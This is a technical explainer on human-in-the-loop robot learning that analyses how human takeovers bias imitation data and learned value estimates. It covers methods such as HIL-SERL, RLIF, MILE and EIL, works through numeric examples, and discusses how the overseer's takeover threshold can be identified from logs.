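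A robot arm is easier to take over, but Xu and colleagues still found that training on takeovers produced worse policies. They compared ordinary takeovers with an interface that let the human push gently on the arm while the policy kept running. With the same learning method, the gentle corrections led to success rates 45 percentage points higher on the book task and 30 points higher on the belt task. Policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling the fingers back before a book could stand.

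A competent correction can also conflict with what the agent is learning. Across about 40,000 takeover steps, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the human's actions with those of the agent's final policy in the same states. The reference Q-values were higher for the final policy's actions, although both the humans and the final policies succeeded about 70–80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to humans and agents solving the task differently, rather than to a lack of human skill. For instance, a person may grasp an object from the left while the agent learns to grasp it from the right.

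If an agent that has to copy each correction averages a move to the left and a move to the right, it may go straight into the object. Even a policy that can represent both moves may switch between them halfway through. However, the evidence for different solutions is indirect. The reference policy tends toward its own solution, so its Q-values may be biased against the human's.

How much this matters depends on the overseer's skill. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested several learning methods with simulated overseers of varying skill. HG-DAgger was competitive with the best methods when the overseer always succeeded at the task. When overseers succeeded only about half the time, it fell well behind a method that used takeovers as hints about what to try.

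### When takeovers beat extra demonstrations

The selection that distorts takeover data also makes it efficient. On the raised path, an expert labelling every step would need 900 labels to produce 90 examples at the edge, while takeovers produce the same number with 99 labels. If the agent already handles the centre well, most of the 900 labels would teach it nothing new.

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off with a robot that scooped rice from one bowl into another. They trained a policy on 20 demonstrations, then added either more full demonstrations or an equal number of takeovers.

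| Training data | Total recorded time | Rice moved in 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations | 272 s | 4.0 g |
| 40 demonstrations | 574 s | 19.8 g |
| 20 demonstrations and 20 takeovers | 378 s | 35.4 g |
| 60 demonstrations | 869 s | 41.0 g |
| 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers | 466 s | 49.2 g |

Takeovers did better in both comparisons, and the final policy needed 46% less recorded time than the one trained on 60 demonstrations. Each rice figure is an average of only ten trials, and the standard deviations for the policies compared were about 9 to 14 grams. The difference between 19.8 and 35.4 grams is convincingly large, but the difference between 41.0 and 49.2 could be chance.

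Tang and Zhi found a similar advantage on seven real two-armed tasks. Their initial policies, trained on 30 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 30.9% of attempts on average. Ten more demonstrations raised this to 56.0%, while two rounds of human takeovers raised it to 68.6%. The takeovers required about 180 seconds of human control per task, compared with 465 seconds for the demonstrations. However, extra demonstrations did better on three of the seven tasks, by one or two attempts out of 25.

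These times understate the human time takeovers require, because they leave out the time the overseer spent watching. That may not matter if someone has to supervise the robot anyway, but if a person watches only to collect data, the watching could cancel out much of the time saved.

Other comparisons also favor takeover data over full demonstrations. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, used software to predict failures and pause the robot for a human correction. The corrections improved performance much more than the same amount of extra demonstration data. Hu and colleagues' robot learned to put a shirt on a hanger with 78.3% success from five hours of data, including takeovers. An earlier system had reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, although on a different robot. On Hu and colleagues' robot, takeovers at least halved the data needed to match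 the performance achieved with full demonstrations.

In all of these studies the demonstrations stayed in the training set, unlike in the experiment where Xu and colleagues trained further on corrections alone. In the path example, keeping 900 steps of demonstration, all in the centre, alongside the 99 takeovers would put 90 of the 999 steps, or 9%, at the edge. The agent itself spends about the same share of its steps there, 10%. The network that can't tell the positions apart would then steer at 0.9° instead of 9.1°. The match with the agent's own share depends on the amounts chosen. Drawing half of every training batch from the takeovers would raise the edge's share to 45%.

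A good balance of states in the training data can't make up for bad actions. In *ROVE*, a humanoid policy trained on both takeovers and demonstrations did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

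## How rescues distort learned values

A critic learns from how episodes turn out, and episodes with a takeover often turn out well because a person stepped in. The critic then credits dangerous states with successes the robot couldn't have achieved alone.

On the raised path, the overseer took over on 90 of the robot's 100 visits to the edge. The robot reached the goal after all of those takeovers, but on only two of the other ten visits. The success rate in the log is therefore

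$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92,$$

while the robot alone succeeds 20% of the time. If we take success from the centre as certain, drifting to the edge seems to cost 0.08 when it costs 0.80.

In general, a takeover rate of $g$ inflates the value of a state by

$$g \times (V_{\text{after takeover}} - V_{\text{agent alone}}),$$

which at the edge is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The inflation is therefore largest with an attentive and skilful overseer. One who caught every visit to the edge would make it look as safe as the centre.

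The error matters most when the riskier option also has some benefit. Suppose the discount is 0.99, the route down the centre takes 30 steps and a shortcut along the edge takes 15. The centre route is worth 0.74. The shortcut is worth 0.79 at the logged success rate, but only 0.17 if no human can take over. A critic based on the log would assign the shortcut a higher value than the centre route.

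### How the inflated value spreads backwards

Most critics learn by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state towards the reward on that step plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$\text{target for } V(s) = r + \gamma V(s').$$

Repeated updates carry the reward at the goal back through the rescue to the edge, and then to the robot's own mistake, the step from the centre to the edge. Without a discount, that step gets a target of 0.92. Earlier choices are overvalued too. If walking fast leads to the edge half the time, its value appears to be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.96, when for the robot alone it is 0.60.

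In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how success after a rescue distorts the values a robot arm learns. The success raises the values of the bad actions that made the overseer step in. Because the agent learns to choose actions with high values, it may then repeat those mistakes. With their discount of 0.98, a mistake 20 steps before the success can still receive a value of about 0.67.

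HIL-SERL's critic has some protection against this because its target uses the action that the agent's current policy would choose in the next state, even if the overseer acted there. With enough data, the critic would learn a value of 0.2 for the agent's action at the edge and pass that back to earlier states instead of 0.92. But the log has only ten examples of the agent acting there, against 90 successful human actions, so a neural network may generalise from the human's successes to the agent's action. If the overseer always takes over at the edge, the log has no data to correct that estimate.

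Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the backward spread with an artificial bonus for takeover steps, meant to encourage the agent to explore what the human had tried. In a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal. Adding a second critic that kept the bonus out of the values of earlier states prevented this. On the path, a one-off bonus of 0.1 per takeover would raise the value of the edge to 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.01. The robot would then do better by getting into trouble than by staying in the centre.

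### Value with and without the overseer

The 0.92 figure is correct as long as this overseer keeps watching. A company that plans to keep an operator on duty may want that figure, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether the robot can work alone.

The supervised value is also accurate only if the overseer keeps behaving as they did in the log. If the same person later watches several robots and catches only half of the visits to the edge, the success rate there falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. Unless the reward includes a penalty for using the overseer's time, a rescued trip counts as much as an unaided one.

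Researchers differ on which value to learn. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, define the robot's objective as its return when it acts alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, define it over the states and actions that the agent and the overseer produce together. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, fit their critic directly to the logged returns, so it estimates the supervised value. They chose this target because successful takeovers then raise the estimates quickly.

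A supervised critic can still help train a robot that works alone. Wang and Wang use their critic only to compare the agent's action with a recorded one in the same state, and the agent copies whichever scores higher. At the edge, this correctly favours the human's action. Their robot learned to pick up and insert a USB plug with 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. However, Wang and Wang changed several things at once and didn't test how much the critic contributed.

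Comparisons like this become unreliable when inflation shrinks the gap in estimated value between a good action and a bad one. Suppose each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The critic would rank drifting to the edge above staying in the centre about 29% of the time with a gap of 0.08, but almost never with the true gap of 0.80.

The same distinction arises when a program corrects a human. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a program can override a chess player's moves. If it can do so only once, the value of a move depends on how the player would finish the game alone. If it can intervene again, the value also depends on those later interventions, which makes the best policy much harder to compute. The paper proposes using the player-alone value anyway when interventions are rare. This approximation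 could be badly wrong on the path, where the overseer takes over on fewer than 10% of all steps but on 90% of those at the edge.

### Overestimation on real robots

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine advise people overseeing HIL-SERL against "persistently providing long sparse interventions that lead to task successes". They warn that such interventions make the critic overestimate values, particularly early in training, and can make training unstable. They found that the robot improved faster when overseers made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

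They warn against long takeovers rather than frequent ones. If the overseer finishes the task, the log records a success even if the robot would have failed on its own. After a short correction, the robot must continue by itself, so the critic is still trained on its later failures. This is practical advice, though, and they don't report an experiment comparing long takeovers with short ones.

Liu and colleagues measured HIL-SERL's overestimation on five real-robot tasks. In episodes that ended in success after a takeover, they compared the critic's values for the robot's earlier mistakes with the returns that followed. The critic's values were too high by an average of 0.019 to 0.114, depending on the task, on a scale where a success is worth 1. Those returns include the rescue, so the critic was too optimistic even about outcomes that included human help. The measurement doesn't show how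 far the critic's values were from the returns the robot would get without help.

Their own method, PACT, lowers the targets for these mistakes when the critic scores the agent's action higher than the human's at the moment of takeover. Its estimates were 0.042 to 0.152 below the recorded returns. On four of the five tasks, they were further from the returns than HIL-SERL's estimates, yet average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%. This makes sense if returns that include a rescue were too high as targets. PACT also pushes the policy directly towards the human's corrections, which accounts for some of the gain. On an insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 60% with this push alone, 80% with the critic correction alone and 90% with both.

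Rescues are probably not the only cause of overestimation. Zhang and colleagues saw robots return to bad states even after repeated corrections. They list several causes, including the mismatch between human and robot behaviour, too little new data for the number of training updates, and the critic's approximation errors. Training also favours actions with high estimates, so it tends to select actions whose estimates are too high.

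A critic can also underestimate the value of early steps. In the *ReF-HIL* experiments, Luo and colleagues tested critics on a 57-step run in which the robot routed cables by itself. After about five minutes of training, a critic without their extra guidance valued the early steps far too low, probably because the reward at the end had not yet spread back that far. This was a single run selected from late in training, but it is a useful counterexample to the idea that takeover data always inflates early values.

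Luo and colleagues also let the overseer mark states as unrecoverable. For each marked state, the critic learns the return of an episode that never succeeds from that point. This supplies some of the failures that rescues would otherwise keep out of the data, provided the overseer is right that the robot could not have recovered.

### When safe states look bad

Takeovers can also make values too low. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the agent gets a reward of −1 on the step before a takeover and 0 on every other step. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers, and it doesn't need a separate reward for completing the task. The overseer doesn't have to be good at the task, but must be more likely to step in when the agent is acting badly.

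Suppose the path crosses a narrow bridge with railings. The robot alone would succeed on every crossing, but a nervous overseer takes over on 60% of them. The expected penalty for the bridge is then 0.6, not far below the 0.9 for the edge, where the robot alone would succeed only 20% of the time. If the robot learns to avoid the bridge, the log will gain few new crossings that could correct the mistake.

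Ending the episode at a takeover can cause a similar error. If the learner treats the end as a failure with no further reward, the value of a state becomes

$$(1 - g) \times V_{\text{agent alone}}.$$

The bridge then has a value of 0.4 instead of 1, so a detour on which the robot falls half the time gets a higher value. The learner can instead treat the takeover as an interruption and estimate the rest of the return, but that estimate depends on how the robot would have done without help, which isn't in the log.

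To cancel the inflation from rescues, a penalty would have to equal the difference between the value after a takeover and the value for the agent alone. This difference is 0.8 at the edge and 0 on the bridge, so no fixed penalty is right for both. Zhang and colleagues use a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover, which is a penalty of 0.1 if we scale success to 1. With this penalty, drifting to the edge would be worth 0.92 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.83, still far above 0.20, and stepping onto the bridge would be worth 0.94 instead of 1.

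The timing of the penalty matters too. In its whiteboard task, *ROVE* by default placed the penalty after the operator had adjusted to the robot's pose. Moving it to the start of the takeover cut success from 65% to 50% when the critic had a long planning horizon. With the earlier penalty, the operator's awkward first movements came after it, so the critic could assign them the high value of the recovery that followed.

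Penalties can still be useful. In Luo and colleagues' tests on simulated and real robots, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variants. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' tests, where real people supervised two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. HIL-SERL also failed, so the penalty may not have been the cause.

### The asthma patients

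Medicine has a well-known case of value inflation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. One program learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

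Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule that asthma patients were at lower risk was therefore correct under normal care, but using it to decide admissions could have sent them home without the treatment that kept their risk low. Caruana and colleagues write that these patients are at much higher risk without hospital care.

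Intensive care may not explain the whole difference. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk about the same rule, people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, an advantage that doesn't depend on what the hospital does after they arrive.

The edge of the path still looked slightly worse than the centre, whereas asthma looked like an advantage. Rescues can reverse the order on the path too. Suppose that one step in from the edge, the robot succeeds 70% of the time on its own and the overseer takes over on only 10% of visits. The logged success rate there is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, so the edge, at 0.92, looks safer.

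The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on data from the project. It learned the same rule, but an expert could remove the asthma term or change it by hand. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the reason.

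Sudden changes in predicted risk can point to such effects. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) examines how pneumonia deaths vary with blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Without treatment, the risk should rise smoothly with the level. The recorded risk jumps instead, which suggests that doctors treat patients differently above certain levels. Engineers could similarly check a critic for values that rise as the robot gets closer to danger.

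## Models of takeover as a value judgment with a threshold

Engineers can estimate the takeover rate in each state from a complete log, but the rate alone doesn't explain why the overseer steps in. Several methods therefore assume that the overseer judges how well the agent is doing and takes over when its performance looks bad enough. If this assumption is right, the overseer's decisions provide information about how good the agent's actions were.

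### A line between acceptable and bad

EIL, the method that also learns from the agent's own steps, uses the simplest version of this model. Spencer and colleagues assume that the overseer leaves the agent alone while it stays within a region of good-enough states and actions, even if the overseer would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as the agent leaves that region.

The learner represents the region with a score, $Q_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. A high score means a bad action, so the agent always picks the action with the lowest score. The edge of the region is a fixed score, $B$. Each part of the log then puts a constraint on the scores, with a penalty for breaking it:

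| Part of the log | Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps, except just before a takeover | $Q_\theta(s,a) \le B$ | $\max(0,\ Q_\theta(s,a) - B)$ |
| Agent's last steps before a takeover | $Q_\theta(s,a) > B$ | $\max(0,\ B - Q_\theta(s,a))$ |
| Overseer's steps | $Q_\theta(s,a) < Q_\theta(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'} \max(0,\ Q_\theta(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,a'))$ |

Suppose $B = 0$ and the agent's action just before a takeover has a score of −0.4. The penalty is 0.4, and training raises the score until it reaches the threshold.

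Despite the letter $Q$, the score isn't an expected return. Nothing relates the scores in one state to those in the next, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean twice as bad as 0.4. The threshold $B$ is also arbitrary. Spencer and colleagues set it to 0, but adding 5 to $B$ and to every score would leave all the constraints and the agent's choices unchanged.

The overseer's own threshold does affect how well the agent learns. In a driving simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how strict a simulated overseer was and found that an intermediate setting worked best. A very strict overseer had to supply more actions and kept the agent from reaching varied states, while a very lenient one gave it too little to learn from. The overseer also has to be consistent. In a simulated racing game, the overseer was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking scenes, and EIL learned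 quickly at first but then stopped improving.

### A gap between two actions

In EIL's model, the overseer judges the agent's action against a fixed standard. In RLIF's, they ask whether they could do better. Luo and colleagues give the overseer a reference value function, $Q_{\text{ref}}$, which rates each action in each state. The probability of a takeover is

$$g = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{human}}) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{agent}}) + \delta, \\ 1 - \beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

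The threshold $\delta$ is the largest gap in value that the overseer tolerates. With $\beta = 0.95$, a typical choice, the overseer steps in on 95% of the steps where the gap exceeds $\delta$ and on 5% of the others. Even a faultless agent would then have only about a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a takeover. The formula also gives needless and missed takeovers the same rate, although a real overseer might often miss a mistake and rarely step in needlessly.

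The model separates judging from driving, since $Q_{\text{ref}}$ can come from a much better policy than the one the overseer uses to act. A passenger can recognise bad driving without being able to drive well. Luo and colleagues varied both abilities on a simulated two-legged walker. In the results below, 100 is the score of a reference expert:

| Overseer's own skill | Poor judgment | Medium judgment | Good judgment |
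|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |
| About 20 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |

An overseer who could barely make the robot walk, but judged it well, trained a better agent than a skilled overseer with poor judgment. The 78.9 is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50, but the bottom row shows a clear benefit from better judgment.

Luo and colleagues also compared takeovers that followed the formula with takeovers at random times. One of the tasks was to turn a pen with a robot hand:

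| Task | Overseer's own skill | Value-based takeovers | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 |
| Pen | About 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walker | About 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 |
| Walker | About 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 |
| Walker | About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 |

On the walker, random takeovers produced agents about as good as the overseer, probably because RLIF sometimes penalises the agent's steps but not the overseer's. The agent therefore learns to prefer the overseer's actions even when takeovers are random. With value-based timing, the agent could far outperform a weak overseer. The comparison doesn't fully isolate timing, because value-based takeovers became rarer as the agent improved, while random ones came at a set rate.

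Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best possible one. The limit is the shortfall of the overseer's policy or the reference policy, whichever is smaller, plus

$$\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with those two policies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.005$, the extra term is 0.1. With $\delta = 0.05$ it is 1, which is no guarantee at all if success is worth 1. The proof also assumes that the overseer's own policy would never fail the overseer's test.

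The simulations used a slightly different rule from the one above. The overseer stepped in when 97% of the value of their own action exceeded the value of the agent's. The tolerated gap is therefore 3 when the overseer's action is worth 100, but 0.3 when it is worth 10. The rule fails for negative values. If both actions are worth −10, 97% of that is −9.7, which is higher than −10, so the overseer would take over from an agent that had chosen the same action.

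### An expected action and the effort of stepping in

Overseers of physical robots usually can't see an action before the robot carries it out. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) therefore models an overseer who compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and who also considers the effort of stepping in. An overseer who expects a robot arm to hit a glass jar at the edge of a counter will probably take over, but if the jar is plastic, the collision matters less and may not justify the effort.

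If the overseer has action $a$ in mind, the probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the overseer's mental model of the robot, so the middle term is the value they expect from its next action. $c$ is the effort of taking over. An account of the work by USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, describes this effort as physical or cognitive. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below $x$, which makes this a probit model. With a gap of 3 between the two values, the takeover probability is $\Phi(1) = 0.84$ if $c = 2$ and $\Phi(-1) = 0.16$ if $c = 4$.

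Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the overseer is good at the task but not perfect, and chooses actions with probability

$$\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a''} e^{Q(s,a'')}}.$$

The overall takeover probability averages over the actions the overseer might have in mind. As an invented example, suppose a car is approaching an obstacle and the overseer expects it to drive on. Driving on has a value of 0, swerving 1 and braking 3, and $c = 2$:

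| Overseer's intended action | Probability of intending it | Takeover probability if intended | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.710 |
| Swerve | 0.114 | 0.159 | 0.018 |
| Drive on | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to a takeover probability of 0.73 and shows a selection bias within the model. The overseer intends to brake 84% of the time, but 97% of recorded takeovers show braking (0.710 out of 0.729), because an overseer who has a weaker alternative in mind usually leaves the car alone. MILE is trained as if the recorded actions were a fair sample of the overseer's policy. That does little harm when one action is clearly best, but it would make the overseer look more decisive than they are.

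### Replacing values with log-probabilities

The learner doesn't know the Q-values in this formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık remove them by taking the logarithm of the overseer's policy:

$$\ln \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - \ln \sum_{a''} e^{Q(s,a'')}.$$

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when we compare two actions:

$$\ln \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_{\text{human}}(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

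In the car example, braking and driving on have probabilities of 0.844 and 0.042. The logarithm of their ratio is 3, which is exactly the gap in value. The takeover probability becomes

$$g(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{human}}}\Big[\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[\ln \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_{\text{human}}(a' \mid s)\big] - c\Big)\Big].$$

It now depends only on two policies and the cost, so MILE needs neither a reward nor a critic.

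The drawback is that a habit looks the same as a judgment of value in this model. Suppose an overseer grasps an object from the left 95% of the time and from the right 5%, although both work equally well. The log-probability gap is $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$. If the overseer expects the robot to go right and $c = 2$, the model predicts a takeover about 79% of the time, even though there is nothing to correct.

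MILE uses a neural network for each policy. One network represents the overseer's mental model of the robot. The other represents the overseer's policy, and it is also the policy that the robot will follow after training. For continuous actions such as arm movements, training minimises

$$J = \lambda J_1 + (1 - \lambda) J_2,$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. $J_1$ penalises poor predictions of when takeovers happen. If the model gives a takeover a probability of 0.2 and it happens, the penalty is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.6$; with a predicted probability of 0.8 it would be only 0.2. $J_2$ penalises the policy for giving a low probability to the overseer's recorded actions.

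$J_2$ uses only the takeovers and trains only the policy, much like behavioural cloning. $J_1$ uses every step and trains both networks. When a takeover is unexpected, training can lower the probability that the policy assigns to the robot's expected action, or make the mental model predict a worse action. After training, the robot keeps the policy and discards the mental model.

### How well the models fit real overseers

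In simulation, MILE matched or beat five other methods on a lunar lander task and three robot-arm tasks. But the simulated overseers used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, which probably gave it an advantage. The results show that MILE can learn from overseers who follow this formula, but they don't show whether people follow it.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also had a person supervise a robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. The initial policy, cloned from 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. After four iterations with three supervised attempts each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods improved little. This is impressive for only twelve attempts, but it is one task, and a good result doesn't show that the takeover formula is correct.

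Their study with ten participants tested the formula more directly. Participants supervised the same robot and took over whenever they wanted, with no instructions about how often. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a rule that always predicted none. That rule is easy to beat because participants had control about 30–40% of the time, so it was right only 60–70% of the time. MILE also beat an ordinary neural network trained on takeovers from earlier iterations. This comparison is more informative, although an ordinary network would probably need more data than a few attempts provide. The sample was also narrow, since all ten participants were aged 20 to 28 and did a single task.

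RLIF has also worked with a real person overseeing a robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance, succeeding in all 20 test trials after about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success. These results suggest that the person's takeovers carried useful information, but Luo and colleagues didn't check whether the takeovers followed the formula.

More direct evidence counts against both formulas. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the reference Q-value of the agent's action by that of the best action and compared takeover steps with steps without a takeover. The ratio was nearly identical in the two groups, although RLIF and MILE both imply that the agent's actions should be worse on takeover steps. They conclude that people react to stalled progress over several steps instead.

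However, single actions may matter too little for this comparison to detect. In a task with one reward at the goal and a discount of 0.99, an action that wastes three steps still has 97% of the best action's value. The participants may also have judged actions differently from the reference values. MILE might do somewhat better because the states it receives include the three previous time steps, but Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it doesn't model how people wait before stepping in.

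### Learning the gate from examples

Cai and colleagues' AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism) is a less theoretical approach that learns a score to predict takeovers. In each state where the human took over, the human's action gets a training target of −1, and the agent's current action gets +1 if it differs from the human's by more than a set distance. A temporal-difference update spreads the scores to earlier steps so that the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake.

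The agent requests help when its score is higher than 95% of the scores for its own past states. As it learns to match the human, fewer of its actions receive the +1 target. With about 2,000 steps of expert control, AIM reached 82% success in simulated driving, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Without the temporal-difference update, success fell to 57%.

The experts in these tests were trained neural networks, and in the initial episodes they took over whenever their action differed enough from the agent's. AIM therefore learned a rule much like the one built into its training targets. The distance between two actions can also be a poor measure of danger, because the same small steering error may be harmless on an empty road and fatal beside a cliff.

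### Different thresholds behind the same log

Even if the value-gap model is right, a log may not reveal the overseer's threshold. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the gap in value between the overseer's action and the one they expect from the agent, and let $\sigma$ be the amount of noise in their decisions. Then

$$g(s) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta(s) - c}{\sigma}\right).$$

With enough data, the log determines $g(s)$ and therefore the fraction in brackets, but not the three quantities inside it. A gap of 3 with a cost of 2 gives the same takeover probability, 0.84, as a gap of 5 with a cost of 4.

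On the raised path, the overseer takes over at the edge with a probability of 0.9, so the fraction there is 1.28. In the centre, with a probability of 0.01, it is −2.33. The true gaps are 0.8 at the edge and 0 in the centre, so two equations give the two unknowns, $\sigma = 0.22$ and $c = 0.52$. A learner that has only the log can't choose between these explanations:

| Explanation | Gap in centre | Gap at edge | Cost $c$ | Noise $\sigma$ |
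|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Everything doubled | 0 | 1.6 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| 1 added to the gaps and the cost | 1 | 1.8 | 1.52 | 0.22 |

Under the last explanation, the robot does badly even in the centre, and the overseer tolerates this because taking over takes so much effort. We can still infer from the log that the robot does worse at the edge than in the centre, if $c$ and $\sigma$ are the same in both places. Even this ranking can be wrong if taking over is harder in some positions, or if several overseers have different thresholds.

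The same problem arises in general models of choice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) analyses a model in which the log odds of choosing one option over another equal a sensitivity parameter times the difference in their values. It proves that if the values are fixed and differ, choices determine the sensitivity. If the values are also unknown, choices cannot determine the sensitivity, because doubling the values and halving the sensitivity leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

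More data from the same task doesn't necessarily help. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) points out that even perfect knowledge of someone's policy in one environment determines their rewards only up to reward shaping, which adds bonuses that don't change the best policy. These bonuses shift all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, so they cancel out of an absolute gap between Q-values, but they would change who takes over under RLIF's 97% rule.

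MILE narrows the possibilities by assuming a fixed relationship between the overseer's values and how often they choose each action. Given that assumption, their actions during takeovers reveal the gaps between those actions. But the log contains no record of what the overseer expected the robot to do. If $c$ is too high by 1, the mental model can often compensate by expecting a slightly worse action. Korkmaz and Bıyık don't estimate $c$ or $\sigma$ from data. They set both by hand for each task, and the last column below follows from their settings:

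| Task | $c$ | $\sigma$ | Takeover probability with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Button press | 150 | 200 | 23% |
| Drawer opening | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Simulated peg insertion | 75 | 175 | 33% |
| Real block insertion | 70 | 100 | 24% |

The costs differ so much because the scale of the log-probabilities depends on the policy. If a policy draws actions from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, an action one unit from the mean has a log-probability 50 below the peak. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is 200 below. The higher cost for pressing a button (150) than for opening a drawer (60) therefore doesn't mean that pressing a button takes more effort to supervise.

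On all the robot-arm tasks, the formula predicts a takeover on at least a fifth of steps even when the overseer expects the robot to do as well as they would. This is hard to reconcile with interpreting $c$ as the effort of stepping in. In the simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned $c$ to keep the overseer's share of control below 30%, so it partly served to set the takeover rate.

Every explanation gives the same probabilities for the same overseer's takeovers of the same agent, so the ambiguity affects these predictions only once the overseer or agent changes. If training halves the gap, an overseer with an initial gap of 3 and a cost of 2 will take over 31% of the time, while one with an initial gap of 5 and a cost of 4 will do so 7% of the time. A learner that uses the gaps as values would also get the size of the agent's mistakes wrong.

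### Measurements that could separate them

One remedy is to measure the danger independently. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer from a person's yes-or-no decisions how they weigh two kinds of mistake. If a missed failure is four times as bad as a needless takeover, the best rule is to take over when the chance of failure exceeds 20%. Engineers who know the chance of failure in each state can look for the level at which the overseer starts to step in. In a simulator that can restore past states, they could measure that chance by letting the agent continue from the same moment many times.

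Borderline cases are the most useful for estimating the overseer's threshold. On the path, the chance of failure is either 0 or 80%, so almost any threshold in between would fit the overseer's behaviour. Seeing whether the overseer takes over in a state with a 30% chance of failure would narrow the range.

Response times could also help separate values from thresholds. In a drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, and then decides. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) proves that choices and response times together determine both the thresholds and the options' values relative to one of them. An ordinary takeover log doesn't contain these response times, because it records when the overseer took control but not when they began considering it. Researchers could approximate them by introducing a fault at a known moment and measuring how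 long the overseer takes to respond.

### When avoiding takeovers isn't enough

A learner can succeed without recovering the overseer's values. Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a 6-by-6 grid where leaving the best route led to much lower reward. The values it learned differed from the true ones, but its policy followed the best route from start to goal. The takeovers in this test ruled out almost every alternative, but a more tolerant overseer would rule out far fewer.

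Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse how many policies can avoid takeovers under a given threshold. If the overseer steps in at every departure from a single best policy, only that policy avoids all takeovers. As the tolerated gap grows, more policies avoid them, including some that never complete the task. In one simulation, the overseer stopped a lunar lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. The policy trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided takeovers but never landed.

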